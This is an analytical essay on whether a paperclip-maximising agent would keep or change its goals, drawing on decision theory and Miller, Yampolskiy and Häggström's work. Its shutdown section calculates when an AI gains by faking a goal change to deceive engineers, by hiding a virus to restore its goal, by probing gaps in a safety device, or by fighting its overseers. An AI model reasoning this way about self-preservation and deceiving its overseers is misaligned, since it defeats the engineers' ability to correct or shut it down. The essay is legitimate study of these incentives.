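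A goal can still be stable even if nothing requires it to be. Ferrero (2014) points out that if someone continues to think that the same action has the most reason in its favour, a pressure at each moment to intend that action will produce a stable intention. Similarly, a maximiser has a reason to protect its goal today and will have the same reason tomorrow. But it isn't required to keep a goal because it had that goal yesterday. If an accident on Thursday gave it the goal of making staples, it would spend Friday protecting that goal and wouldn't try to restore the old one.

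Hedden's view allows a maximiser to consider what happens after its goal changes. It can treat its later self as it would treat any other machine. If keeping its own goal and converting a rival's staple machine would each yield 1,000 more paperclips, it would value the two equally.

### The Russian nobleman

People sometimes try to stop their later selves from acting on different goals. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells Derek Parfit's well-known case of a young Russian count, whom Pettigrew calls Pyotr. Pyotr is a socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it, and arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes Anna promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, Pyotr has become bourgeois, and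 when his father dies he asks Anna to cancel the document.

Parfit expects us to agree that Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because we usually think that someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr can't release Anna because he is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young man who received the promise.

If the older man is a different person, though, it is less clear what right the younger one had to give away his inheritance. Our sympathies may also have more to do with the peasants than with identity. If the young Pyotr had been a reactionary who made Anna promise never to let him give his land to the peasants, many of us would hope she broke her promise when he later became generous.

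Given their different goals, it is rational for the young man to precommit and for the older man to try to escape the commitment. Means-rationality concerns how each of them can get what he wants, not whose goal Anna should serve. To decide whose goal to serve, she needs some other standard, such as the morality of promises or her own view of who ought to own the land.

A paperclip maximiser that expected to lose its goal would also look for someone like Anna to guard against its later self. It might lock its wire away and give the key to a guard who would refuse to hand it back. It wouldn't care whether its later self was the same person, or whether the guard was morally bound to refuse. Another paperclip maximiser might be the ideal guard.

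### Planning for a change of goal

Economists and decision theorists study such cases as problems of dynamic choice, in which an agent makes a series of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* explains that changing or otherwise awkward preferences can lead to a series of decisions that serves a person's long-term concerns very badly. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1956 that people who discount the future in certain ways will depart from their own plans even if nothing unexpected happens. He wrote that they can either bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning.

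Peter Hammond's 1976 paper on changing tastes gives the example of a potential addict. At first, she would most like to try a drug and then stop, and would least like to become addicted. But once she has tried it, she will prefer to continue. She can't get the outcome she likes best just by planning to stop, so if she foresees the change, she may do better never to start.

The same structure arises for an agent that wants paperclips today and knows that it will want only staples tomorrow, whatever it does. It has two machines to choose from:

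- **Build the simple machine today.** It will make 400 paperclips tomorrow, and the agent can't adjust it.
- **Build the flexible machine today.** Tomorrow the agent must choose a setting:
  - **Paperclips:** the machine makes 1,000 paperclips.
  - **Staples:** the machine makes 1,000 staples.

Three types of agent would get different results:

| Type of agent | Choice today | Choice tomorrow | Paperclips | Staples |
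|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Flexible machine | Staples | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sophisticated | Simple machine | None | 400 | 0 |
| Resolute | Flexible machine | Paperclips | 1,000 | 0 |

The naive agent plans to make 1,000 paperclips, but overlooks that it won't want to when the time comes. The sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts that it would set the flexible machine to staples, so it compares 400 paperclips with none and builds the simple machine. Collins uses the same distinction in *Sophisticated present bias* for people who give in to temptation. Many of us know that we will eat any cookies in the house, and a sophisticated shopper would take this into account before buying them.

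If the sophisticated agent could weld the flexible machine's switch to the paperclip setting by giving up 50 paperclips, it would do so and get 950. This is Strotz's first remedy, and building the simple machine is an example of his second.

The resolute agent gets the most paperclips without welding anything. Edward McClennen, who introduced resolute choice, held that a rational agent can adopt the plan that looks best at the start and carry it out later because it has adopted it. But tomorrow the agent in this example will want only staples. If it then chooses 1,000 paperclips over 1,000 staples, it must also care about keeping to its plans, or have some mechanism that makes it do so.

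McClennen's approach is more attractive when both the earlier and the later agent gain. Suppose the flexible machine has a third setting that makes 700 paperclips and 200 staples. This gives the agent more of both the paperclips it wants today and the staples it will want tomorrow than the simple machine would. We could see the plan as a bargain between the earlier and later agents. But once the machine exists, the later agent can break the bargain and have 1,000 staples instead of 200.

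DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses Hedden's view to question whether rationality requires agents to stick to their earlier plans. If an agent isn't in principle a single decision-maker over time, the staple agent has no more reason to carry out yesterday's plan than a stranger's. Resoluteness would still be useful to the agent that makes the plan. Today's maximiser would give up to 599 paperclips to make its later self resolute if the simple machine were its only alternative.

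### Choosing on behalf of several selves

So far, each agent has chosen by the goal it has at the time. Many people think this is too narrow when a choice will change what they value. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses such choices, including whether to have a first child. Paul argues that a person can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she becomes one, and that becoming one may change her central preferences. So she can't assign a utility to the outcome by imagining it, and she doesn't know which preferences she will have afterwards. Paul suggests that she could decide instead by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like.

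A maximiser considering a switch to staples doesn't have this problem. It assigns utility to the number of paperclips, not to what it is like to want staples, so it only needs to predict what it would make after the change. This prediction might be difficult, but not because the maximiser can't imagine the experience. Paul's solution doesn't help the maximiser, because it places no value on discovery for its own sake.

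Pettigrew asks whether our present, past or future values should guide such choices. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her selves at different times. The present self is the chief executive and decides for them all. It should use its own beliefs, because all the selves share the aim of believing what is true. But it should use a weighted average of all their utilities, since the others could complain if it considered only its own.

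Suppose an agent wants paperclips today and will want staples from tomorrow, and can't prevent the change. It has to decide today whether to build a machine that will make 1,000 paperclips over the next ten days or one that will make 3,000 staples. Let w be the weight it gives to its later goal, so that its present goal has weight 1 − w, and count each paperclip or staple as one point by the goal that values it. The two options score as follows:

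- Paperclip machine: (1 − w) × 1,000
- Staple machine: w × 3,000

| Weight on the later goal (w) | Paperclip machine | Staple machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 300 |
| 0.25 | 750 | 750 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 0 | 3,000 |

The agent should build the paperclip machine if the weight on its later goal is below one quarter, and the staple machine if it is above. A weight of 0 means evaluating the choice only by the present goal, and a weight of 1 means evaluating it only by the later goal.

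The threshold is different if the agent can prevent the change. Keeping its goal scores 1,000 whatever the weight w, because the agent will make 1,000 paperclips and still value them. Switching scores 3,000w, which is higher only if w is more than one third.

Pettigrew works through a similar choice for Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work has a utility of 6 for her. Police work has a utility of only 2 by her past and present values, but joining the police would change her values and raise that utility to 18. She should join only if she gives more than one quarter of the weight to her future self as a police officer.

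Giving all selves equal weight can lead to disturbing advice. An agent that weighted its present and future selves equally would switch to staples, since 1,500 is more than 1,000. A person in an oppressive society might likewise be told to learn to like the oppression, even if she could help reduce it. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He proposes that, other things being equal, a self should get less weight the further its relevant values are from one's present values.

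This also protects people from later selves with very strong preferences. With w fixed at 0.1, the agent that can't prevent its change should build the staple machine if it would make more than 9,000 staples, since 0.1 × 9,000 is 900. On Pettigrew's proposal, a later self that values the staple outcome so highly is further from the present self and gets less weight. He uses this to defend Fernando, who is thinking of irrevocably committing 10% of his pension to charity although he knows he will later want his children to have the money. The younger Fernando can reasonably bind the older one, however strongly the older one will feel.

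Like the later-goal rule, the weighted sum depends on the choice of units. If each staple counted as half a point, the verdict on the unavoidable change would switch at a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.25. Pettigrew acknowledges that some philosophers think utilities can't be compared even between a person's earlier and later selves.

How the outcomes are described can matter too. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a child. Adoption scores 2 if he describes the outcome only as becoming her parent, but 0 if he also specifies whether she turns out to be introverted or extroverted. Not adopting scores 1 either way. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. The paperclip agent would therefore have to include the number of staples in its calculations before it cared about staples.

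Even on this account, an agent can't justify a choice just by predicting that it will be glad afterwards. A maximiser that switched to staples would be glad it had, but if it had switched to drawing pins instead, it would be equally glad of that. Pettigrew objects that this reasoning ignores what the agent values now. It also makes the wrong comparison, because it uses the later self's ranking of the two outcomes instead of how highly each possible later self would value the outcome it actually gets.

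### Agents without well-being or a lasting identity

Pettigrew's reasons for considering other selves come from human life. One is that we benefit from the sacrifices our past selves made. An agent that now wants staples might have inherited a factory from its time making paperclips. A person in its place might feel obliged to make a few paperclips in return, but this agent has no reason to be grateful, because gratitude produces no staples.

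Another reason to care about our future selves is that we share memories, beliefs and values with them. After its goal changed, a maximiser might keep all its memories but none of its earlier values. The shared memories would give it a reason to care about its later self and the change in values would weaken that reason, but the number of paperclips doesn't depend on either.

The later self's complaint is also harder to take seriously if the agent has no well-being. When Fernando gives away part of his pension, his older self will have less to leave to his children and may be unhappy about it. If a machine that wants staples gets none, its utility function has a low value, but perhaps nobody is worse off. If the machine does have well-being, people may have moral reasons to care about how its life goes, but the present maximiser would still care only about paperclips.

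It may not be clear how many selves to count. Pettigrew assumes, for simplicity, that every possible outcome contains the same number of selves. Software can copy itself, so this assumption could easily fail for a maximiser. Suppose it makes three copies that want staples, then gives itself and each copy equal weight. Staples would have three quarters of the total weight, although nobody has discovered anything in their favour. The agent could give any goal as much weight as it liked by making enough copies with that goal.

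A pure maximiser would also lose paperclips by following the weighted rule whenever the weight on its later goal changed its decision. Its present goal is therefore best served by giving no weight to a later self that wants staples. Someone could argue that rationality requires a higher weight, but they would need a reason that applies even to agents that don't care about fairness, well-being or their own identity.

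An agent whose preferences switch back and forth can be exploited. Suppose it has 100 staples on Monday, when it wants paperclips, and a trader gives it 90 paperclips for them. On Tuesday it wants staples again, and the trader gives it 80 staples for the 90 paperclips. In two days it has lost 20 staples. Pettigrew accepts that such an agent is open to exploitation, but denies that this makes it irrational. If two people with opposite tastes controlled the same supplies on alternate days, the trader could make the same profit from them without either being irrational.

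On Monday, an agent that foresaw the second trade could accept the paperclips, lock them away and get rid of the key. This would serve its goal at the time as long as it gave up fewer than 90 paperclips for the lock, though on Tuesday it would wish it had kept the key.

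## When would changing its goal lead to more paperclips?

Bostrom and Omohundro expect agents to protect their goals, but both describe cases where an agent could better achieve its current goal by changing it.

### The exceptions that Bostrom and Omohundro allow

Omohundro says an agent will protect its utility function except in three circumstances. It may have a preference about the function itself, like an agent that wants its stored utility function to equal zero. It may want to save the storage space the function takes up. Or it may want to influence other agents who can inspect the function. A pure paperclip maximiser has no preferences about its own utility function, so only saving space or influencing other agents could give it a reason to change it.

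Suppose the maximiser's utility function includes a rule for counting paperclips made of a rare alloy, and storing this rule uses up the steel for 5 paperclips. If the rule has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever mattering, and would then save 2,000 paperclips, it is worth only 2 paperclips in expectation, so the maximiser should delete it. Omohundro thinks such cases are unlikely.

He is more interested in how changing a goal can influence other agents, an idea he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent can add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would set back its other goals, and then reveal the change to a possible attacker. If the attacker believes it, the agent may never have to take revenge.

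Bostrom describes two ways an agent could benefit from changing its goals because of how others would respond. The first is social signalling. Others use an agent's goals to predict how it will behave, so an agent might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments to get better deals. The second is that others may have preferences about the goals themselves. A donor who disapproves of paperclip maximisers might give wire to any agent that adopts a more respectable goal, even if he doesn't expect its behaviour to change.

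In a footnote, Bostrom discusses an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which tells it to consider what its choices are evidence for, as well as what they cause. Such an agent might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe and tend to choose as it does. Adopting a goal of helping them would then be evidence that they have adopted a goal of helping it. But Bostrom points out that the agent could get the same result without changing its goal, by acting at each moment as if it had the new one. This would not work when others look at the goal itself.

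In a later essay, Omohundro describes agents that change their goals under pressure. A system that has become very poor might accept a marketer's payment to add promoting the marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system would rather keep only some of its original goals than be completely destroyed. A criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to avoid imprisonment.

### Promises and threats that nobody believes

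Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop these exceptions into a more general account. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Their rule is that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off as measured by its current one. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases:

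- The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The expectation of doing better restates the rule, and they think an agent will usually have it only if the other two conditions hold. A paperclip maximiser cares how others treat it only because their treatment affects the number of paperclips.

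Miller and colleagues also point out that the best way to behave sometimes includes changing the goal. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you change your utility function. Good behaviour alone would not satisfy him, nor would it satisfy a supplier who checks an agent's code before sending it wire.

In Miller and colleagues' simplest example, a game with two periods, Alice plays either Nice or Mean, and the maximiser then decides how to respond. They give no payoffs, so these numbers are only illustrative. Playing Nice costs Alice $10 and lets the maximiser make 100 extra paperclips. Rewarding her would use up wire for 30 paperclips and be worth $20 to her. Punishing her would use up wire for 20 paperclips and cost her $40.

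| What happens | Extra paperclips | Result for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| She plays Nice and gets the reward | 70 | Gains $10 |
| She plays Nice and gets nothing | 100 | Loses $10 |
| She plays Mean and gets nothing | 0 | No change |
| She plays Mean and gets the punishment | −20 | Loses $40 |

Suppose the maximiser promises Alice the reward if she plays Nice. Once she has, it can get 100 extra paperclips by breaking its promise or 70 by keeping it, so it will break the promise. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, and the maximiser gets nothing.

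A threat fails for a similar reason. If Alice plays Mean despite the threat, the maximiser would lose 20 paperclips by punishing her and gain none. She knows the maximiser won't punish her, so she plays Mean.

The maximiser could solve both problems by changing its utility function to subtract 50 from P for each promise or threat it fails to carry out. After Alice plays Nice, giving the promised reward scores 70 and withholding it scores 100 − 50 = 50. After she plays Mean, carrying out a threat scores −20 and letting her off scores −50. If Alice can see the new function, either a promise or a threat will persuade her to play Nice. Under the old function, which counts only paperclips, the promise is worth 70 and the threat is worth 100.

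If Alice notices the change, the threat is better than the promise, because the maximiser never has to carry it out. If she doesn't notice, she will play Mean. The maximiser would then have to spend 20 paperclips on punishing her if it had made a threat, but would owe her nothing if it had made a promise. If there is a 50% chance that she won't notice, the threat is worth 40 paperclips on average and the promise 35. If the chance is 70%, the threat is worth 16 and the promise 21.

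Even after Alice has played Nice, the agent would have a reason to keep the penalty, because by then it judges its options by the new function. Under that function, keeping the promise scores 70, while deleting the penalty and breaking the promise scores 50, provided the penalty applies to promises the agent breaks after deleting it. The argument for goal preservation is usually a reason not to change a goal, but here it also helps make the change believable.

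### Why can't it simply decide to keep its word?

The idea that an agent can gain by limiting itself is much older than the paperclip maximiser. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that someone trying to deter an opponent may benefit from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. For example, if the maximiser had a punishing machine that nobody could switch off, it would have fewer options after Alice played Mean, so Alice would play Nice.

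Building such a machine is different from intending to punish her. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) explains why the intention may be impossible to form. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because the enemy would learn the truth from spies or leaks. If the attack came, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the world. But it would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

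Kavka argues that it is right to form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. An intention can have effects apart from those of the intended act. Here it is likely to prevent the attack, and if it does, nobody retaliates. Yet Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. If she pledges to herself that she will retaliate, she is only trying to form the intention.

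A paperclip maximiser has the same difficulty, even though it isn't virtuous. It knows that it would lose 20 paperclips and gain none by punishing Alice, so it can't rationally intend to punish her. It can give its later self a reason to do so by changing its utility function.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought a rational agent could escape without changing its preferences. He held that an agent should adopt the disposition that best serves its aims and then act on it, even when another act would serve those aims better. He contrasted *straightforward maximisers*, who choose the best available act each time, with *constrained maximisers*, who are disposed to cooperate with others like themselves.

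Suppose two agents each choose whether to share their tools, and each cares only about how many paperclips it makes itself. If both wanted the largest total, they would have no conflict. They make 300 paperclips each if both share and 100 each if neither does. If only one shares, it makes none and the other makes 400. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent makes 100 more by not sharing, whatever the other does, but both make more if both share than if neither does. Two straightforward maximisers make 100 each, while two constrained maximisers who recognise each other make 300 each.

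MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, doubts that Gauthier's solution works with fixed preferences. He takes up Mark Vorobej's objection that a disposition to retaliate serves the agent's aims before an attack, but that afterwards a disposition not to retaliate serves them better, so the agent should switch. MacIntosh concludes that the agent should change its preferences whenever having different ones would best satisfy those it has now. On this view, an agent's preferences, as well as its actions, can be rational or irrational given what it currently prefers. This is very close to the rule Miller and colleagues gave nearly thirty years later, though MacIntosh doesn't mention AI.

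According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1984 theory was supposed to make both assurances and threats rational, but his 1994 theory, in *Assure and Threaten*, was supposed to do so only for assurances. MacIntosh argues that neither theory succeeds, and that an agent must revise its aim before it can rationally intend to carry out either an assurance or a threat. Whether carrying out the threat would then be rational is also disputed.

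People may already have preferences that work like this. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) points out that a blush can embarrass a liar, but that being known to blush can be a great advantage when a situation requires trust. In his economic model, people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help them bind themselves to acts that will later seem unattractive. A blush is good evidence because few people can control it, but an artificial agent that can rewrite itself at will has to find another way to convince people.

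### A change that prevents a shutdown

Miller and colleagues open with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers fear it will become powerful enough to turn them into paperclips. The maximiser considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and that they would probably guess this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

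Suppose there is a 90% chance that the engineers will shut the maximiser down if it keeps its goal, but a 10% chance if it changes its goal so that it shares its resources with them. If it stays on, it will make 1,000 paperclips with the old goal and 500 with the new one.

| Choice | Chance of staying on | Paperclips if it stays on | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
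| Change it and share | 90% | 500 | 450 |

The maximiser should therefore change its goal, and this would be true even if it had to give away much more than half of its resources. If it uses a share s of its resources for paperclips, it expects 0.9 × 1,000 × s = 900s. This equals 100 when s is one ninth, so the change increases the expected number of paperclips as long as the maximiser will still use more than a ninth of its resources to make them.

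Equal weights don't guarantee equal shares, however. Suppose each piece of wire can make either one paperclip or one useful object for the engineers, and the new utility function adds the two numbers. The agent will have no reason to prefer any particular division. If it then finds a way to make the useful objects with slightly less wire, it will stop making paperclips. A function that multiplies the two numbers would work better. With 1,000 pieces of wire, an equal division gives 500 × 500 = 250,000, while 600 of one and 400 of the other gives only 240,000. The maximiser therefore has to predict what its new goal will lead it to do, and can't rely on the weight the formula gives to paperclips.

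The benefit of the change also depends on whether the engineers can see it. If they can't, they will treat the changed agent like the old one and shut it down with a probability of 90%. The agent would then expect 0.1 × 500 = 50 paperclips, half as many as if it had kept its goal. If there is a 50% chance that they will see the change, it expects 250. Changing its goal leads to more expected paperclips only if that chance is above one in eight.

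The maximiser would do even better if it could keep its goal and convince the engineers that it had changed it. Suppose they treat it as a sharer if the deception works and always shut it down if they discover it. With a 20% chance of discovery, the maximiser expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 720 paperclips from pretending, compared with 450 from a real change. A real change is better only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. In Miller and colleagues' story, the agent considers pretending but decides that the engineers would be too likely to catch it.

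Other agents know that it has this incentive, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could show others its code, or rewrite it to make its utility function easier to find. Agents that want to keep the rest of their code private could all let a program inspect it and reveal only their utility functions. An agent's behaviour also tends to reveal what it wants, unless it hides this by making choices that serve its goals less well.

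Even a genuine change may not last. Before changing its goal, the maximiser could hide a virus that would restore the old goal years later. The changed agent would spend resources looking for such a virus, and other agents would trust it less because they would suspect one too. Both effects reduce the number of paperclips the maximiser can expect from the change.

### Bargains between agents with different goals

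Two agents with different goals can each give some weight to the other's goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser have enough wire between them for 1,000 objects of either kind. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the fight destroys 40% of the wire. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 600 = 300 of the objects it wants. If they share the wire equally, each gets 500.

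If a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to share wire but keep their old goals, the agreement may not last, because each will seize the other's wire when it gets the chance. But if both adopt a joint utility function, such as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of thumbtacks, they would use the wire in the same way, so neither gains by seizing it or needs to guard it from the other. Only half of the paperclip maximiser's effort now serves its old goal, but it has gained an ally that also makes paperclips. Miller and colleagues call this "conservation of preferences".

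An agent considering such a bargain also has to predict its later bargains. If the joint utility function adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them, a new ally that hated paperclips might offer so many extra thumbtacks that the agents would accept having no paperclips. The original maximiser should count that risk against the first bargain.

Bargaining is harder when one side is much stronger. Suppose an agent that wants only green paperclips meets one that wants only blue paperclips and already controls most of the wire. The blue agent could change the green agent's goal by force, but the struggle would leave it with 10,000 fewer blue paperclips, so it asks the green agent to change voluntarily.

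If the green agent has no chance of winning and the blue agent offers nothing in return, there will be no green paperclips either way, so the green agent has no reason to agree or refuse to change its goal. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of winning and making 100,000 green paperclips, it expects an average of 1,000 from refusing. The blue agent would give up enough wire for up to 10,000 paperclips to avoid the struggle. If it offered 5,000 green paperclips in return, both agents would be better off by their present goals.

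It isn't clear how the green agent could make sure that the blue agent keeps its side of the deal. Once the green agent's goal has changed, neither agent will want green paperclips, and both will want to melt them down for wire. Having the blue agent make the green paperclips first helps if the green agent cares only about how many are ever made. If it also cares how long they last, it should insist that the blue agent's utility function always give some weight to green paperclips.

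The green agent might agree much more readily if its goal were slightly different. If it wants paperclips of any colour, and has been making green ones only because green paint is cheap, it can switch to blue without changing its final goal. If it wants only to succeed at whatever goal it has, it will gladly adopt one that the stronger agent is already achieving. In that case it is judging the change by the goal it will have afterwards, and it was never a maximiser of green paperclips.

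### Changes that can backfire

A commitment that helps against one opponent may be disastrous against another. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one changes its goal so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. But if both have made the same change, they can't agree and both get nothing. For a maximiser bargaining over 100 spools of wire, the commitment would be worthwhile only if it expected to meet few agents that had done the same.

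A commitment to honesty can also lead to fewer paperclips. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and raid only the surrounding fields if it isn't sure. Suppose the agent will make 100 paperclips if the attacker leaves, 80 after a raid and none if the castle is destroyed.

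If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids the fields, so the agent makes 80 paperclips. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. The agent then makes 100 paperclips half the time and none the other half, for an average of 50.

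A maximiser can also lose out by refusing to change its goal. Miller and colleagues compare an agent that could make itself honest with a person who, before a first date or a criminal trial, could cast a spell forcing herself to tell the truth. If everyone knows she could cast it, they will trust her less when she doesn't. Being able to change its goal can therefore leave a maximiser worse off than an agent that can't.

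A maximiser might also protect itself from blackmail by changing its goal so that it hates giving in. If potential blackmailers can see this, they will probably leave it alone. But it is hard to define blackmail without ruling out ordinary trade. A café that won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays is also withholding something to get money.

Some changes exploit an enemy's hostility. A maximiser that expects to meet agents that will want to harm it could make itself hate green paperclips and let everyone know. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of more paperclips of any colour. The trick works only if the enemies don't realise why it made the change, and if the changed agent doesn't destroy more green paperclips than they make.

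### How much depends on the competition?

Miller and colleagues expect an agent's willingness to change its goal to depend on how powerful the agents around it are. If it is by far the most powerful, it has little to gain from pleasing or frightening anyone, so it keeps its goal. If a few others are strong enough to matter, it will probably change its goal somewhat.

An agent that would make more paperclips by changing its goal could do better by fighting once it grew stronger. Suppose the maximiser in the shutdown example can also fight the engineers, and will make 1,000 paperclips if it wins and none if it loses. Changing its goal is worth 450 paperclips, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 45%. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, likewise argues that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how the expected utility of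 cooperation compares with that of conflict.

Miller and colleagues' third environment is much harsher. Many agents compete for the resources they need to survive, and they don't coordinate to reduce the competition. All have the same technology, and any that falls slightly behind its peers will die. Every day, each agent meets another at random, and the more weight its utility function gives to being a good partner, the more it gains from the meeting. If most agents give this 60% of the weight, one that gives it 61% will attract more cooperation, and the others will starve unless they match it. The weight keeps rising until almost nothing is left for the agents' original goals.

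Each step may still be the best choice for a paperclip maximiser, because an agent that spends 1% of its resources on paperclips makes more of them than one that has died. But all the agents would achieve more of their original goals if they agreed on a limit, such as never giving more than half the weight to being a good partner. Miller and colleagues leave open whether such an agreement could last, because two neighbours might break it in a way that only they could observe.

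They also say that the agents might not all end up with the same utility function. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a stable population could contain both.

They think these cases conflict with a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal in any environment. A more intelligent maximiser would understand game theory better, so it might make changes to its goal that a less intelligent one would miss. They accept the weak version, which says only that more or less every such combination is possible in at least one environment. The weak version seems closer to what Bostrom needs, because his thesis is about which combinations are possible, and a paperclip maximiser with no rivals would still be possible.

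### Can it get the same benefits and keep its goal?

If the maximiser changes its goal, its later self will sometimes choose other things over paperclips. So it should usually keep its goal if it can influence others just as well by other means.

An enforceable contract would be enough in the game with Alice. If a court took wire for 50 paperclips from any agent that broke a promise, a pure maximiser would give Alice her reward, because it would end up with 70 paperclips instead of 50. The maximiser could also leave the reward with a third party who would hand it over once Alice had played Nice. These methods require a court or third party that the maximiser can't overpower or deceive, so they become less reliable as it grows more capable.

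Reputation can give the maximiser a reason to keep its promises without a court if the game continues. Suppose Alice will trust the maximiser until it breaks a promise and will then play Mean for ever. Breaking a promise gains 30 paperclips now but loses 70 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always the same, the maximiser should keep its promises as long as that chance is above 30%. At 50%, for example, there will be one more round on average, so breaking a promise would gain 30 paperclips and lose an average of 70.

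Miller and colleagues point out that the maximiser's ability to change its goal weakens this incentive. The maximiser could break its promise, keep the extra 30 paperclips, and then add the penalty for dishonesty to its utility function to win Alice back. If she expects this, she has less reason to trust its reputation and may insist that it change its goal before the first round.

A maximiser can sometimes get more paperclips made by handing everything over to a more capable AI. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions that the less capable of two AIs with the same goal might destroy itself so that the other can take control. If one maximiser could make 1,000 paperclips with the available wire and another could make 1,500, the weaker one should give up its wire, and perhaps its own metal too. It would lose its power and its existence, but its goal would stay the same. Handing resources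 to an agent with a different goal makes sense only if the maximiser gets enough in return.

The maximiser could also bind its later actions. Brams and Kilgour, writing about nuclear deterrence, think Gauthier's reasoning makes sense only when precommitments ensure that the agent will carry out its threats. A machine that punished Alice automatically would be such a precommitment. McClennen's resolute agent would not need the machine, as long as others could see that it was resolute.

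In the shutdown example, the maximiser could install a device that sends half of its wire to the engineers and switches the maximiser off if it tampers with the device. If the engineers trusted this as much as a change of goal, the maximiser would again expect 450 paperclips. It might do even better, because it would still want only paperclips in situations the device didn't cover. Suppose it knows it will later find wire for another 200 paperclips beyond the device's reach. The agent with the device would use all of this wire for paperclips, while the agent with the new goal would share it equally. With a 90% chance of staying on, the agent with the device would expect 630 paperclips and the agent with the new goal would expect 540.

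But the engineers have reason to prefer changing the agent's goal, because an agent that still wants only paperclips will keep looking for gaps in the device. The more ways it could harm them that nobody can list in advance, the less they will trust a device that blocks only the known ones. If the agent has less than about a 77% chance of staying on with the device, it will expect fewer than 540 paperclips and should change its goal instead.

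## Is the original goal still being pursued after such a change?

In the shutdown example, a maximiser expects 450 paperclips if it changes its goal and shares its resources with the engineers, and 100 if it keeps its goal. Ceasing to care only about paperclips can therefore serve its original goal, which was to have paperclips, not to keep wanting them. Describing this as achieving a goal by undermining it sounds contradictory because "undermining" can also mean bringing about fewer paperclips, which would defeat the goal.

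Whether the agent is still pursuing its old goal depends on whether we mean the outcome, its reason for changing, or its reasons for acting afterwards. Suppose that in each of these cases the engineers would have shut the agent down if it had done nothing.

| What happens | More paperclips as a result? | Did it change for the sake of paperclips? | Does it later act only for paperclips? |
|---|---|---|---|
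| It changes its goal and the engineers leave it on | Yes | Yes | No |
| It changes its goal and the engineers shut it down anyway | No | Yes | It never acts again |
| A memory fault changes its goal and the engineers leave it on | Yes | No | No |
| It keeps its goal but installs a device that makes it share | Yes | It didn't change | Yes |

In the first case, the agent changed for the sake of paperclips and got more of them, but its goal is now only partly about paperclips. After the memory fault there are just as many paperclips, but it would be odd to say that the agent achieved its goal, just as a farmer who wants rain doesn't achieve anything when it rains.

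### Can an aim defeat itself?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes two ways in which a theory about what to aim at can be self-defeating for an individual. Applied to aims, the distinction is this:

- An aim is **indirectly self-defeating** if someone who tries to achieve it will, on the whole, achieve it less well.
- An aim is **directly self-defeating** if someone is certain to achieve it less well by succeeding, every time, in doing the act that best achieves it.

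His main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person's one supremely rational aim is that her own life go as well as possible. Someone can be worse off for being purely self-interested even if she never makes a mistake. He sets aside people who pursue the aim incompetently, like a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and often gets caught.

Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver a large reward for a lift, payable when they reach his home. But he can't lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what would be worse for him. Once home, he would gain nothing by paying, so the stranger doesn't believe him and he spends the night in the desert. He can't decide to pay, because he knows that he won't. He would have been better off as a trustworthy person who sometimes acts against his own interests.

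Parfit denies that the self-interest theory condemns itself. The only aim the theory gives him is that his life go well, and being purely self-interested isn't part of that aim. The theory therefore implies that he should make himself trustworthy if he can. If he doesn't, his night in the desert is no more an objection to the theory than a patient's death is an objection to medical advice the patient ignored.

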